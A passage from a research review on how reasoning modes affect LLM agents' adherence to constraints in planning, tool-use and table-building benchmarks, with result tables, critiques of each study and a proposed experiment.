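Senthil Kumar then sorted the 25 types into three groups. The table shows how thinking changed the pass rate for each group, in percentage points. The last column covers four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family.

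| Group | Examples | Qwen3, all answers | Qwen3, answers of similar length | Hunyuan, range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (5 types) | Total word count, frequency of a letter, number of placeholders | +5.3 | +3.6 to +4.7 | +10.6 to +20.1 |
| Precision (9 types) | No commas, all lowercase, an exact closing phrase | −8.5 | −2.3 to −1.6 | −9.6 to −5.3 |
| Neutral (11 types) | Number of bullet points, required keywords, valid JSON | +0.6 | 0.0 to +1.9 | +1.6 to +4.1 |

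This is roughly the reverse of what over-fixation predicts. VeriTrip proposed that thinking models get the details right at the expense of the whole. Here, thinking helped with global constraints such as word counts, which depend on the entire answer, and hurt with local ones such as comma bans, which a single comma can break.

The grouping came after the results, however. A type went into the Precision group because thinking consistently hurt it in Qwen3, so the negative Qwen3 figure was guaranteed in advance. Likewise, a type could enter the Planning group only if thinking had mostly helped or at least done no harm. The Hunyuan results are the real test, because Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before looking at them. All four Hunyuan models showed the same split, even though thinking left one of them unchanged on whole requests and improved the other three. (The Hunyuan figures give each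 type equal weight while the Qwen3 figures give each condition equal weight, so only the directions are comparable.)

The Hunyuan results support the split but not necessarily the labels. Counting sentences, paragraphs or bullet points also requires keeping track of the whole answer, yet all three types are in the Neutral group because thinking had no stable effect on them in Qwen3. The claim that thinking helps with counting and coordination therefore describes five types fairly well but is doubtful as a general rule.

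Part of the harm to exact form comes from longer answers. If a model has a 0.1% chance of making an error on each word, a 150-word answer is error-free 86% of the time and a 217-word answer 80% of the time. Thinking lengthened the smallest model's answers by an average of 67 words, and those of the other four models by 11 to 34. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, most of the Precision penalty disappeared. This comparison may overcorrect, because some failures change the length of the answer. For example, a model that fails to repeat the request before answering writes a shorter answer, so matching by length discards that failure.

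Senthil Kumar also examined whether the models had overlooked the conditions they broke. A separate model, trained to rank search results, scored how closely the reasoning related to each condition. For Planning conditions, this score had almost no correlation with success (0.02). It was highest, averaging 2.82, in the 39 cases where thinking broke a condition that the model had met without it. In the 73 cases where thinking fixed a condition, it averaged 1.28. The models therefore seem to have considered those 39 conditions and still failed to meet them. However, 39 cases is a small sample, and the score measures whether the reasoning is on topic, not whether it is correct.

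A further experiment examined what the models compute while reading the prompt, before they write anything. When a model met a condition in one mode and broke it in the other, Senthil Kumar copied internal values from the successful run into the failing one, one component of one layer at a time. At least one copy repaired the failure in 52% of 156 Precision cases and 31% of 59 Planning cases. This fits the idea that thinking helps with counting partly through the reasoning the model writes out, which copying these values can't supply. The comparison is not symmetrical, because the Precision repairs used values from runs without thinking and the Planning repairs used values from runs with it.

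Puzzles in which every rule affects the others also favour long reasoning. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models on puzzles with no facts to look up. The task is to draw a path across a grid while obeying rules such as keeping stones of different colours apart. Long reasoning gave three to five times the accuracy of standard answering, but the best model still solved only 16.0% of the puzzles step by step, compared with 98.0% for people.

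### Earlier evidence that reasoning loses instructions

Two papers from May 2025 had reported less favorable results. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told models to reason step by step before answering. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models then met fewer conditions, and Llama 3 8B's score fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Every model also did worse on ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests whose conditions depend on one another.

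Li and colleagues traced many failures to reasoning that focused on content and neglected simple requirements, such as a word limit, or that led the model to add helpful extras. For example, a model told to answer only in a foreign language might append an English translation. Reasoning helped with other requirements, such as using the letter q six times. These findings partly match Senthil Kumar's later distinction between counting and exact form, but the two studies disagree on some types of requirement. Li and colleagues report that reasoning helps with wrapping an answer in quotation marks, for example, while Senthil Kumar found that it made Qwen3 worse at this.

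Their explanation concerns attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. They averaged the attention that a model paid to the words of the user's conditions while it wrote its answer, and compared the two settings:

attention drop = average attention when answering directly − average attention when answering after reasoning

The drop was positive in most cases. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was larger when reasoning had made the answer worse than when it had made it better.

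Some of this drop is automatic, because attention weights add up to 1 across all the text the model can see. If a model spread its attention evenly over a 100-word prompt, each word would get 1%. After 400 words of reasoning, each would get 0.2%, even if the model hadn't lost track of anything. The reasoning may also restate the conditions, and the model can then attend to the restatement instead of the original. The difference between good and bad outcomes is more informative, but it is a correlation in a very small model.

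Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, focused on the length of the reasoning. They tested 23 reasoning models on 420 maths problems with added conditions such as "no commas" or "answer in Chinese". The best model, Qwen3-14B, met all the conditions on 50.7% of the problems. Within each of the three models whose reasoning length they examined, longer reasoning tended to meet fewer conditions.

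Harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so Fu and colleagues lengthened the reasoning artificially. Whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to end its reasoning, they inserted "Wait" to make it continue. The more often they did this, the fewer conditions the model met. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning puts too much distance between the instruction and the answer.

They then repeated the instruction at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3-32B met every condition for 59.3% of the problems instead of 43.8%, but the reminder also lowered its share of correct maths solutions from 70.0% to 63.8%. This version also made the reasoning longer, so the improvement suggests that distance from the instruction does more harm than length. The result is probably the best evidence in either paper that a model can lose track of an instruction while it reasons.

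Later work has narrowed these conclusions more than overturned them. Much of the drop in performance that Li and colleagues measured came from prompting ordinary models to reason, and built-in thinking does far less harm. In their own results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4 points on IFEval and 0.8 on ComplexBench when it used its thinking mode. Li and colleagues also found no meaningful relationship between reasoning length and performance. Senthil Kumar found weak correlations, in which longer reasoning went with slightly more failures on Planning conditions and slightly fewer on Precision ones.

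Whether reasoning appears to help also depends on which conditions are tested. Fu and colleagues give nine examples of their conditions, and six belong to types that Senthil Kumar later put in the Precision group, including lowercase text and an exact closing phrase. A benchmark built mainly from such conditions will tend to make reasoning look harmful. A travel plan has some of them, such as a required output format, but most of its difficulty comes from schedules and totals.

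### Tool use under several constraints

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) brought tools back into the comparison with *CCTU*, a set of 200 cases in which an agent must answer a question with about nine tools available while obeying an average of seven types of constraint. Constraints can limit the number of tool calls, set their order, define valid inputs or specify the form of the answer. A program checks every step and alerts the agent to any violation.

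Nine models attempted each case three times in each mode. The middle column of the table counts a case as solved only if the agent answered correctly without ever breaking a rule. The last column also counts cases where the agent broke a rule and then corrected itself.

| Model | No rule broken, off → on (%) | Corrections allowed, off → on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0 → 18.2 | 20.3 → 24.5 |
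| GPT-5.1 | 14.2 → 16.5 | 18.2 → 22.8 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 10.0 → 14.8 | 18.2 → 20.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 7.0 → 10.7 | 21.3 → 24.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.5 → 9.0 | 17.0 → 18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.2 → 10.5 | 19.0 → 19.3 |
| o3 | 8.0 → 8.2 | 11.5 → 11.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5 → 14.8 | 34.5 → 34.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.7 → 7.7 | 22.7 → 21.3 |

Thinking helped most of the models a little. The strict score rose by an average of 1.4 points, far less than on DeepPlanning. The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and o3 hardly changed, possibly because the switch did not turn their reasoning off completely. Both reason by default, and DeepPlanning has no results for either with thinking off.

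Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 93 successes in 600 attempts to 89, which is within the variation between runs. Kimi K2.5 fell further, from 64 to 46, but that is still an average of only six fewer successes per 200-case run. Qwen3.5-Plus, the exception on DeepPlanning, did better here with thinking on, so its DeepPlanning result doesn't look like a fixed trait of the model.

Ye and colleagues attribute the two declines to overthinking and give an example of each. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find out which vehicles the European Parliament had voted to ban from sale from 2035. Both with and without thinking, its first search left out the vehicle type and found nothing. Without thinking, the model kept its other search terms, added "combustion engine" and found the answer. With thinking, it added the vehicle type but changed the subject from "vehicle sales" to "emissions". It later restored the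 subject but changed the type of action from "ban" to "approval". Each time it corrected one term, it changed another that had been right, much as a traveller might get back within budget by booking a hotel too far from the museum.

Kimi K2.5 had to find where Palestinians and Israeli police had clashed on 5 April 2023. With thinking turned off, it searched for "Israel" and then for "Palestine", which worked. With thinking turned on, it reasoned that Jerusalem and the West Bank were likely places, tried both and ran out of tool calls.

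These examples may not show bad reasoning. The clashes took place at the Al-Aqsa Mosque, which is in Jerusalem, so Kimi's first guess was factually correct but didn't match the tool's labels. The search that worked for Claude had to include "combustion engine", the answer to the question. With a realistic search tool, both thinking runs might have succeeded.

The third example is more worrying for anyone who relies on an agent to follow rules. Seed-2.0-Pro received an error message requiring it to call one tool in parallel with another from a short list. With thinking on, it reasoned that it had already used the other tool, called the first one alone and got the same error. With thinking off, it followed the message. Yet thinking raised Seed-2.0-Pro's strict score more than any other model's, so a single striking failure is poor evidence of the average effect.

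Thinking also changed which rules the models broke, with no consistent pattern across models. With thinking on, GPT-5.1 became better at respecting limits on particular tools but worse at respecting the limit on total calls, which is a global constraint because every call counts towards it. Ye and colleagues suggest that the extra deliberation led the model to explore more.

### What "overthinking" refers to

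Researchers use "overthinking" for at least three different problems: checking an answer that is already right, making more tool calls than the task needs, and losing track of an instruction. An agent can have any one of these without the others, and only the last is close to what VeriTrip describes.

The clearest evidence of repeated checking comes from simple questions. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, using tasks such as school arithmetic and finding a date some days away. On the easiest date questions, thinking raised the largest model's accuracy from 95.9% to 99.4% and its average output from 71 words to 261. The researchers used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to divide the reasoning into steps and label each one, for example as a verification, a correction or a return to an earlier idea. Most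 of the models they analysed moved steadily towards an answer and then verified it repeatedly, but the largest kept exploring alternatives and sometimes abandoned a correct answer.

Some of this checking helped. On harder date questions, Qwen3-32B scored 83.8% with unrestricted thinking, 80.2% when the researchers stopped it after three verifications in a row, and 68.9% when they stopped it after two. Many answers must therefore have been wrong after two checks. The largest model, by contrast, improved from 52.9% to 62.2% under the two-check limit, with about half the output.

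Repeated checking wastes computation but doesn't by itself make an agent exceed a budget. It could do so indirectly if the agent runs out of tokens (word fragments) before finishing. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (Mia and Amini, 2026) limited models to 4,096 tokens per answer. On GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps, Phi-4-reasoning hit this limit on 164 of 165 questions and left 130 answers incomplete. A travel agent under a similar limit might deliver half an itinerary, which a checker would record as several failed constraints.

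Evidence on whether reasoning leads to excess tool calls is mixed. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.5 made fewer calls on DeepPlanning, but GPT-5.1 exceeded its overall limit more often on CCTU. Mia and Amini list repeated tool use as one of four ways an agent can fail, but their experiment cannot show whether reasoning causes it, because the same small model chose the tools in every configuration and averaged 0.93 calls per GAIA question whichever model wrote the final answer. Excess calls would matter most on tasks with a strict limit, and DeepPlanning's limit of 400 is well above what its agents normally use.

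The best evidence that models lose track of an instruction is the improvement Fu and colleagues got by repeating it, along with the attention measurements and Seed-2.0-Pro's treatment of its error message. However, in Senthil Kumar's Planning cases, the reasoning was more closely related to the condition in the failures than in the successes. A model can evidently lose track of an instruction, but it can also keep track of it and still fail to carry it out, and a reminder would do little for the second problem.

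VeriTrip claims that checking facts causes agents to lose instructions. Even a clear case of a lost instruction would show only that the loss happens, not that checking facts caused it. IFEval and the maths problems gave the models no facts to look up. CCTU did, but Ye and colleagues did not vary how much checking each case required.

### A test that could settle the question

None of these studies counted how much reasoning went into facts and how much into the plan as a whole. WorldTravel compared supplied facts with facts the agent had to look up, but did not switch thinking on and off. DeepPlanning switched thinking on and off, but always made the agent look up its facts. A direct test would combine the two:

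1. Take one model with a thinking switch, and keep its tools, instructions and limits the same throughout.
2. Write travel tasks that each have eight constraints, four local and four global, so that the number of constraints can't affect the comparison.
3. Prepare two versions of every task with the same solution. In one, the prompt supplies all the relevant facts. In the other, the agent has to find them in sources that sometimes disagree.
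4. Run both versions with thinking off and on, several times each.
5. Score facts, individual constraints and whole plans separately, and record missing plans as a separate outcome.

Over-fixation predicts that thinking will help less with global constraints when the agent has facts to check:

interaction = (global pass rate with thinking on − off, facts to check) − (global pass rate with thinking on − off, facts supplied)

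Suppose thinking raises the global pass rate from 50% to 70% when the prompt supplies the facts, but only from 45% to 50% when the agent must check them. The interaction is 5 − 20 = −15 points. That would support a mild version of the claim, that fact-checking reduces the benefit of thinking. The strong version, that thinking makes agents neglect global constraints, requires thinking to lower the pass rate when the agent must check the facts.

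A negative interaction could also result from misread facts. An agent that misreads a closing time will schedule the museum too late, however carefully it checks its timetable. The scoring should therefore test each plan against both the true facts and the facts the agent recorded. A plan that fails only against the true facts contains a factual error, while one that fails against the recorded facts combines them incorrectly.

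The next step is to label the reasoning, much as Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues did. For example, "The museum closes at 17:00" would be labelled as a fact check, and "We arrive at 18:00, so the visit doesn't fit" as a check on the whole plan. Other labels could cover checks on local constraints, changes of plan and repeats of checks that have already succeeded. The labellers should not know whether the plan passed.

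Longer trips will produce more steps of every kind, so it is more useful to compare repeated runs of the same task. If agents over-fixate on facts, the runs that spend more steps checking them should spend fewer on the whole plan and break more global constraints. If the two kinds of steps rise and fall together, fact-checking is not crowding out planning.

The counts would still show only an association. Adding a reminder of the user's requirements at the end of the reasoning, as Fu and colleagues did, would help separate the possible causes. If the agent then meets the global constraints, it had probably stopped taking them into account before the reminder. If the reminder changes nothing, the agent was more likely already taking them into account but could not find a combination that satisfied them.

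The test would need to be fairly large. With pass rates near 50% and independent runs, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√n for n runs in each of the four conditions. With 400 runs per condition, the standard error is five percentage points, so a ten-point interaction would be twice its standard error. The model should also have downloadable weights, because the labellers need the full text of its reasoning and some companies show users only a summary. Runs with thinking off contain little reasoning to label, so they mainly supply the baseline pass rates.

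## Beyond travel: single steps against whole plans, cells against whole tables

The gap between partial and full success also appears outside travel, even in the newest models. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests models on computer tasks in which the work of several agents can conflict. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a mean score of 66.8%, but it fully passed only 28.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 64.2% and passed 25.2%.

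A gap between an agent's score on individual parts and its score on the whole task can have several causes. The task may have too many parts for the agent to get them all right, the agent may leave some out, or one choice may rule out another. Travel planning combines all three, and some other tasks help to separate them.

### The next step or the whole plan

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planning apart from execution, using 4,209 cases from 22 fields. In one mode, a model reads a request and a list of tools, then writes the complete sequence of tool calls before any has run. In the other, it receives a partly completed run, including the results so far, and chooses what to do next. A language model judges the answers against a reference solution but may accept a different route that works.

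The researchers ran twelve models on the same 300 samples in both modes. The table shows six of them, along with their results when predicting two or three steps without seeing any outcomes in between.

| Model | Next step correct | Next two correct | Next three correct | Whole plan correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.3% | 77.7% | 67.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.3% | 83.7% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
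| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.0% | 81.3% | 63.7% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 27.7% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 75.0% | 57.0% | 45.7% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 68.7% | 47.3% | 32.7% | 15.7% |
| **Mean of all twelve** | 76.1% | 63.3% | 47.0% | 42.3% |

Every model did better on the next step than on the whole plan. The difference averaged 33.9 percentage points, but was 5 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 53 for Qwen3-VL-30B.

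The two modes used different standards, though. GPT-5 got more whole plans right than three-step stretches, which would be odd under equal marking, since most plans have more than five steps. In the step-by-step mode, the judge had to count any step that might fail as an error. In the whole-plan mode, models could assume that every tool worked and describe a value ("the list of frames returned from Step 1") instead of supplying it. These differences favour whole plans, so equal marking would probably widen the gap.

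Over short stretches, the p^k rule accounts for nearly all of the decline. Cubing each model's next-step score gives an average of 45.7%, close to the actual three-step average of 47.0%. The rule does not hold for whole plans. Across 1,109 whole-plan tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on 78% of those with up to five steps and 75% of those with more than twenty, while GPT-4o fell from 36% to 4%. The groups at either end are small, but GPT-5 stayed between 73% and 75% in the larger groups. A strong model's failures seem to depend more on the task than on the number of steps.

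The kinds of error also differ. The figures are averages over the twelve models on the full task sets, and one answer can contain several errors.

| Error | Whole plans | Next one to three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a constraint | 37% | 8% |
| Leaves the task incomplete or stops too early | 21% | 2% |
| Invents a fact, tool or result | 14% | 1% |
| Contains a logical error, such as a missing prerequisite | 27% | 27% |
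| Misuses a tool | 12% | 15% |
| Misunderstands the goal | 2% | 6% |

Violated constraints and missing parts are much more common in whole plans than in single steps. A whole plan has more places for both to occur, but it also has more places for logical errors, which did not increase. GPT-5 made logical errors in 16.3% of the step-by-step tasks and 6.3% of the whole plans. However, single steps were marked more strictly, which may hide an increase.

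### What feedback contributes

In the step-by-step mode, the model continues a run that has gone well so far, like a travel agent who only has to choose a museum slot because a suitable flight and hotel are already booked. The earlier choices fit together, and a mistake the model makes at one step can't carry over to the next. The history also contains real search results, so the model doesn't have to predict them, which probably explains why invented facts almost disappear.

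The history also makes it easier to choose the right tool. When Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, GPT-5's score on whole plans fell from 77.3% to 55.4%, while its next-step score fell only from 85.3% to 78.7%.

Because the history always supplied both good choices and real results, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The three-step scores suggest that a short gap in the results does little harm. Models predicting three steps saw no result after the first or second, yet they did about as well as expected from their next-step scores, though clustered failures could hide a small loss.

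Asking a model to revise its work also affected the two modes differently. Sun and colleagues gave InternVL3.5-241B a list of the six error types and had it review its own answers. Its share of correct whole plans rose from 22.0% to 51.3%, while its next-step score fell from 79.3% to 72.0%. With a general request to review, the whole-plan score rose only to 28.7%. The model received no new facts about the tasks, so many of its original plans must have contained errors it could fix. The judge used the same six error types, which may have favoured the plans revised with the list.

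### Forgotten conditions and wrong calculations

*Agent Planning Benchmark* shows that whole plans violate more constraints, but a model can violate a constraint either by forgetting it or by trying and failing to satisfy it. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these two causes. Their 467 test tasks include staff rotas, production schedules, power dispatch and the grouping of students. Every fact is in the prompt and there are no tools, so poor searching cannot explain the failures. A language model marks each answer against a checklist.

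GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting satisfied 92.4% of the checklist items on average and all of them in 63.2% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.4% and 53.3%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking on scored 80.2% and 37.1%. As on DeepPlanning, the two scores can rank systems differently. GPT-5.4 satisfied fewer items at its high setting than at medium (84.6% against 90.0%) but fully solved slightly more tasks (58.6% against 58.1%).

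Zhao and colleagues then assigned one main error type to each failed answer from eleven models, leaving out blank answers and refusals. Wrong calculations or assignments made up 60.9% to 83.5% of the failures, depending on the model. This category includes errors in arithmetic, timing, allocation and logic. Omitted constraints or details made up 4.2% to 19.9%, and failures to keep track of a changing situation made up 5.3% to 11.3%.

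Omissions are far from the largest category of errors, which suggests that forgetting the conditions is not the main reason agents fail. This is consistent with the tiny improvement that reminders brought on TravelPlanner.

Multiplying each error type's share of failures by a model's failure rate gives a rough estimate of how often that error spoils a task. Wrong calculations spoil about 83% of all tasks for Qwen3-32B and 24% for GPT-5.4 at its highest setting. Omissions spoil between 4% and 11% of tasks for all eleven models, with no clear decline in the stronger ones. Better models seem to have improved mainly at working out the plan, so omissions may become a larger share of the remaining failures.

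The labels leave some doubt about both findings. Suppose a rota must give every nurse eleven hours of rest between shifts, and one nurse finishes at 23:00 and starts at 07:00. The model may have ignored the rule or miscounted the eight hours, and the rota looks the same either way. A weak model may also forget a condition in an answer that already contains a worse mistake. Because each answer gets only one label, the omission goes unrecorded.

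Some planning skill carries over between fields. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 PlanningBench tasks, and its average plan-level score on TravelPlanner rose from 28.9% to 46.9%. Training on a similar number of tasks that people had written from scratch raised the score only to 33.9%. Routing and travel is one of PlanningBench's six task families, so the training partly overlapped with TravelPlanner's subject.

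### Tables whose cells do not affect one another

In a rota or an itinerary, one choice can make another unworkable. A table of facts hardly has this problem. One task in *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025 with its date, country, city and venue, which takes 533 rows. An agent that gets the venue wrong in Brisbane can still get it right in Sydney, and correcting one cell never makes another wrong. A complete table is therefore correct if every fact in it is right, but an itinerary with every fact right can still fail.

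WideSearch has 200 such tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. The cell and row scores are F1 scores, which fall when entries are wrong, missing or extra. Jeong (2026) built *Ko-WideSearch*, a similar benchmark of 228 shorter Korean tables, and tested newer models on it. Jeong's cell score covers only the rows an agent found, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Benchmark | Who filled the tables | Cells | Rows | Whole tables correct |
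|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | o3, several agents (2025) | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1% |
| WideSearch | People working alone | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0% |
| WideSearch | Web2BigTable (2026) | 80.1 | 63.5 | 38.5% |
| Ko-WideSearch | GPT-5.5 | 74.3 | 53.7 | 19.3% |
| Ko-WideSearch | Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.5 | 52.9 | 16.2% |

A large gap can therefore arise with almost no interaction between the parts. The English tables average 939 cells. If an agent got each cell right independently 99.9% of the time, it would get a table of that size entirely right 39% of the time. At 99%, it would succeed less than once in ten thousand attempts.

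Real errors are far from independent. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Web2BigTable* that their system had a cell score of 80.1. At that score, a perfect table would be practically impossible if errors fell at random, but the system completed 38.5% of the tables perfectly. Its cell score on the rest must therefore have averaged about 68. People had a slightly higher cell score but completed tables perfectly half as often, although they attempted only 20 tasks.

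Wong and colleagues found that agents missed entries more often than they added wrong ones. The researchers also let Kimi K2 try each task up to 128 times and kept its best result. The cell score came close to 80, but fewer than 20% of the tables were ever entirely right. Their conclusion that finding individual facts is not the main difficulty seems too strong, because even the best attempts still had many cells wrong or missing.

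In Jeong's newer results, wrong cells are a larger problem than wrong rows. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 16% of the tables correctly. In another 66% it had essentially the right rows but at least one wrong cell, and in the remaining 18% its set of rows was substantially wrong. More searching was not associated with better tables. GPT-5.5 led on complete rows with 33 tool calls per table, while Qwen3.6-35B made 66 and ranked near the bottom.

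The share of correct rows also stayed about the same as tables grew, at 35.4% for tables with 8 to 15 rows and 35.0% for those with more than 30. That would be expected if the rows don't affect one another, though many of the largest tables cover sports seasons, which are easy to list systematically. On WorldTravel's tightly scheduled trips, by contrast, success fell as trips had more timing constraints, and it fell faster than independent failures would predict.

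Tables are also easier to divide among agents. In Web2BigTable, a coordinating agent gives separate groups of rows to workers that fill them in parallel. The workers can read one another's findings, mainly to avoid repeating searches and settle conflicting evidence. HiMAP-Travel's parallel agents, by contrast, rely on their shared record of spending and bookings, because each day's choices limit what can be chosen on the other days.

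Recent whole-table scores are scarce. *WebSwarm* (2026) reports that a multi-agent system using GLM-4.5 completed 6.0% of the English tables and had a cell score of 68.8. Two papers from October 2026, *Web$hell* and *FALCA*, give only cell scores for WideSearch, so they don't show whether newer agents complete more tables.

### Checking every action against a formal model

Language models judged the plans in *Agent Planning Benchmark* and PlanningBench. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used a conventional program to judge them instead. Its 50 tasks were written in PDDL, a formal language that gives each action's preconditions and effects, but the models saw only a description in plain English.

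The program, called VAL, starts from the initial situation and checks whether the first action's preconditions hold. If they do, it applies the action's effects and does the same for the next action. At the end, it checks whether the plan has reached the goal. The tasks are strongly coupled because each action changes which others are possible. In a hospital task, for example, moving a patient leaves a dirty bed behind, which can affect where the next patient goes.

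The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in two settings. Offline, the model wrote a complete plan. Online, it acted one step at a time through tools and could inspect the situation at any point, but one impossible action ended the attempt. GPT-4o had the best results in both settings, with 77.5% of the 40 solvable tasks offline and 40.0% online.

The online setting should have been no harder than the offline one, because an agent could read the whole task, write the same plan and carry it out within the limit on tool calls. Instead, agents acted without a complete plan and inspected the situation before only 7.3% of their actions. Impossible actions ended about two thirds of their attempts at solvable tasks. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, the feedback was already in the prompt, whereas these agents had to ask for it. Rarely inspecting the situation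 cannot fully explain the failures, since the offline planners couldn't inspect it at all. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think it more likely that the agents committed to actions too early.

Some prompting methods appeared to help, but none of the gains remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. With only 40 solvable tasks, an offline gain had to reach at least 25 points to be significant after that correction, so some of the gains may be real. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step before answering raised its offline score from 57.5% to 77.5%, and the same method helped GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash but not Flash-Lite. Tree of Thoughts, which explores several partial plans and keeps the most promising, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct request and lowered the scores of three of the four models.

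Two more elaborate agent designs also failed to beat the plain ReAct agent with any model. One added a memory for lessons from malformed tool calls, and the other added a critic that reviewed every action before the agent took it. The critic was the same model reading the same history, and it could not inspect the situation itself. With the critic, the share of attempts ended by impossible actions went from 67% to 66%, while the share that ran out of tool calls rose from 0.6% to 15.0%.

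The model mattered more than the agent design. Average online success ranged from 5% to 37% across the four models, but only from 19% to 23% across the three designs. The researchers deliberately left out thinking models, which already do some of what these methods add, so the results are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

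## Repairs tested on DeepPlanning: search, targeted edits and self-critique

In the tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the agent's design made little difference to how many plans worked. Several projects from the second half of 2026 got larger gains on DeepPlanning by keeping the model fixed and changing something around it. Their results are also evidence of why agents fail. For example, if the same model delivers far more correct trips once a program scores its attempts, part of its trouble must have been recognising a good plan.

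### Searching through whole plans

An ordinary agent builds one plan and delivers it. HyperMCTS, the method from Xiao and colleagues, lets the agent make up to five attempts at each trip. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which spends later attempts on the choices that have worked best so far. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The search follows choices it has already tried, such as an outward flight and then a hotel, until it reaches a point where it has not yet branched.
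2. The model proposes up to three ways to continue, and the search takes one.
3. The model completes the trip from there, and a scoring program gives the whole plan a score between 0 and 1.
4. The search adds that score to its record of every choice on the path.

The agent then delivers the highest-scoring plan. Scoring whole plans matters because a choice can look good until the rest of the plan is in place. In the one-night trip with the $600 budget, the $300 flight looks better than the $340 one until the agent works out when the traveller reaches the museum.

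Standard tree search keeps a separate record for each path, even when two paths include the same flight and hotel in a different order. Xiao and colleagues added a memory that groups results by the set of choices, regardless of order. In their example, two attempts with the same flight and hotel share one record, while a third with a different hotel gets its own.

The search then rates each option as follows:

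rating = average score on this path + bonus for rarely tried options + λ × memory score

The bonus is 1.414 × √(ln N ÷ n), where N is the number of attempts that reached this point and n is the number that took this option. The memory score summarises the results of all recorded plans that contain the option, and λ sets its weight.

The memory score doesn't account for the rest of the current plan. Suppose the search has found that hotel B works with the $340 flight. Hotel B will then have a high memory score even when the agent has chosen the $300 flight, although that pair gets the traveller to the museum after it closes. The memory score only guides the search, which has to rely on the complete plan's score to detect the bad combination.

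With Qwen3.6-27B, HyperMCTS got 33.8% of trips fully correct, compared with 10.4% for a plain ReAct agent. The composite score rose less, from 74.2% to 85.3%. Most of the difference between these two gains arises because a fully correct trip must pass every check. If the eight commonsense dimensions and the personal score were independent, the expected share of fully correct trips would rise from 9% to 27%.

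The same search without the memory got about 22% of trips right, so the memory accounts for half of the improvement. The formula may not be the main reason the memory helps. The first branch has three options, and the first three attempts each go to an untried one, so the formula can influence only two attempts there. Varying λ from 0.1 to 0.9 kept the result between 30.0% and 33.8%. The search also uses the memory in other ways, and the researchers switched off all its uses together, so the comparison doesn't isolate the formula's effect.

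With Sonnet 4.6, HyperMCTS raised the share of correct trips from 13.4% to 30.4%, though a rival search method, FLARE, reached 32.1%. Most of HyperMCTS's gain came from the English tasks, where the share rose from 25.0% to 53.3%, compared with a rise from 1.7% to 7.5% on the Chinese versions of the same trips.

### Where the search gets its scores

For trips, the scores come from DeepPlanning's own checkers. Without them, an agent could easily deliver the itinerary that scores 93.8% but visits one attraction twice, since nearly everything in it is right. HyperMCTS stops early only when a plan scores at least 95%, which no plan with a failed dimension can reach, so the search continues until it finds a fully correct plan or runs out of attempts.

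A real user's agent would not have this feedback. A travel company could write general checks for opening hours or repeated attractions once and use them for every customer. But the personal score measures the plan against a coded version of the user's request, which the benchmark's builders prepared in advance. A real agent would have to translate the user's words into code on its own, as the models did for the solver on TravelPlanner.

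The same checkers also grade the delivered plan, so the agent in effect submits whichever attempt already scored best. If each of five independent attempts had a 10.4% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct 42% of the time (1 − 0.896^5). The true figure would be lower, because attempts at a hard trip tend to fail together. Still, much of the improvement over the plain agent could come from picking out a correct plan after the fact. This selection is less likely to explain the gain from the memory, because the search had the same number of attempts with and without it.

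The shopping results are closer to what a real agent could achieve because the same model judges each cart from the request, product details and coupons, without seeing the reference cart. The share of fully correct carts rose from 46.7% to 60.8% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 41.7% to 52.5% for Sonnet 4.6. The judge's instructions cover matching each requirement to one product, but not finding the cheapest cart. For Qwen3.6-27B, the search took about 122 model calls per cart.

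### Rewriting the harness around common errors

*HGM-Dual* (Paul, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for improving the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and workflow around the model. The method uses the benchmark's checkers only during development, and the finished agent works without them. GPT-5.4-mini plans the trips, while a stronger model, GPT-5.4, edits the harness.

The method builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which its designers developed for coding agents. HGM keeps a family tree of harness versions and repeatedly edits the promising ones. HGM-Dual changes how each edit happens:

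1. A conventional program sorts the failures of the chosen version into categories, such as time feasibility, business hours or budget.
2. The editor receives the version's code, examples of its failures and a summary of which earlier edits helped or did harm.
3. The editor writes three new versions. One is an open-ended improvement, and the other two target the most frequent and second most frequent categories of error.
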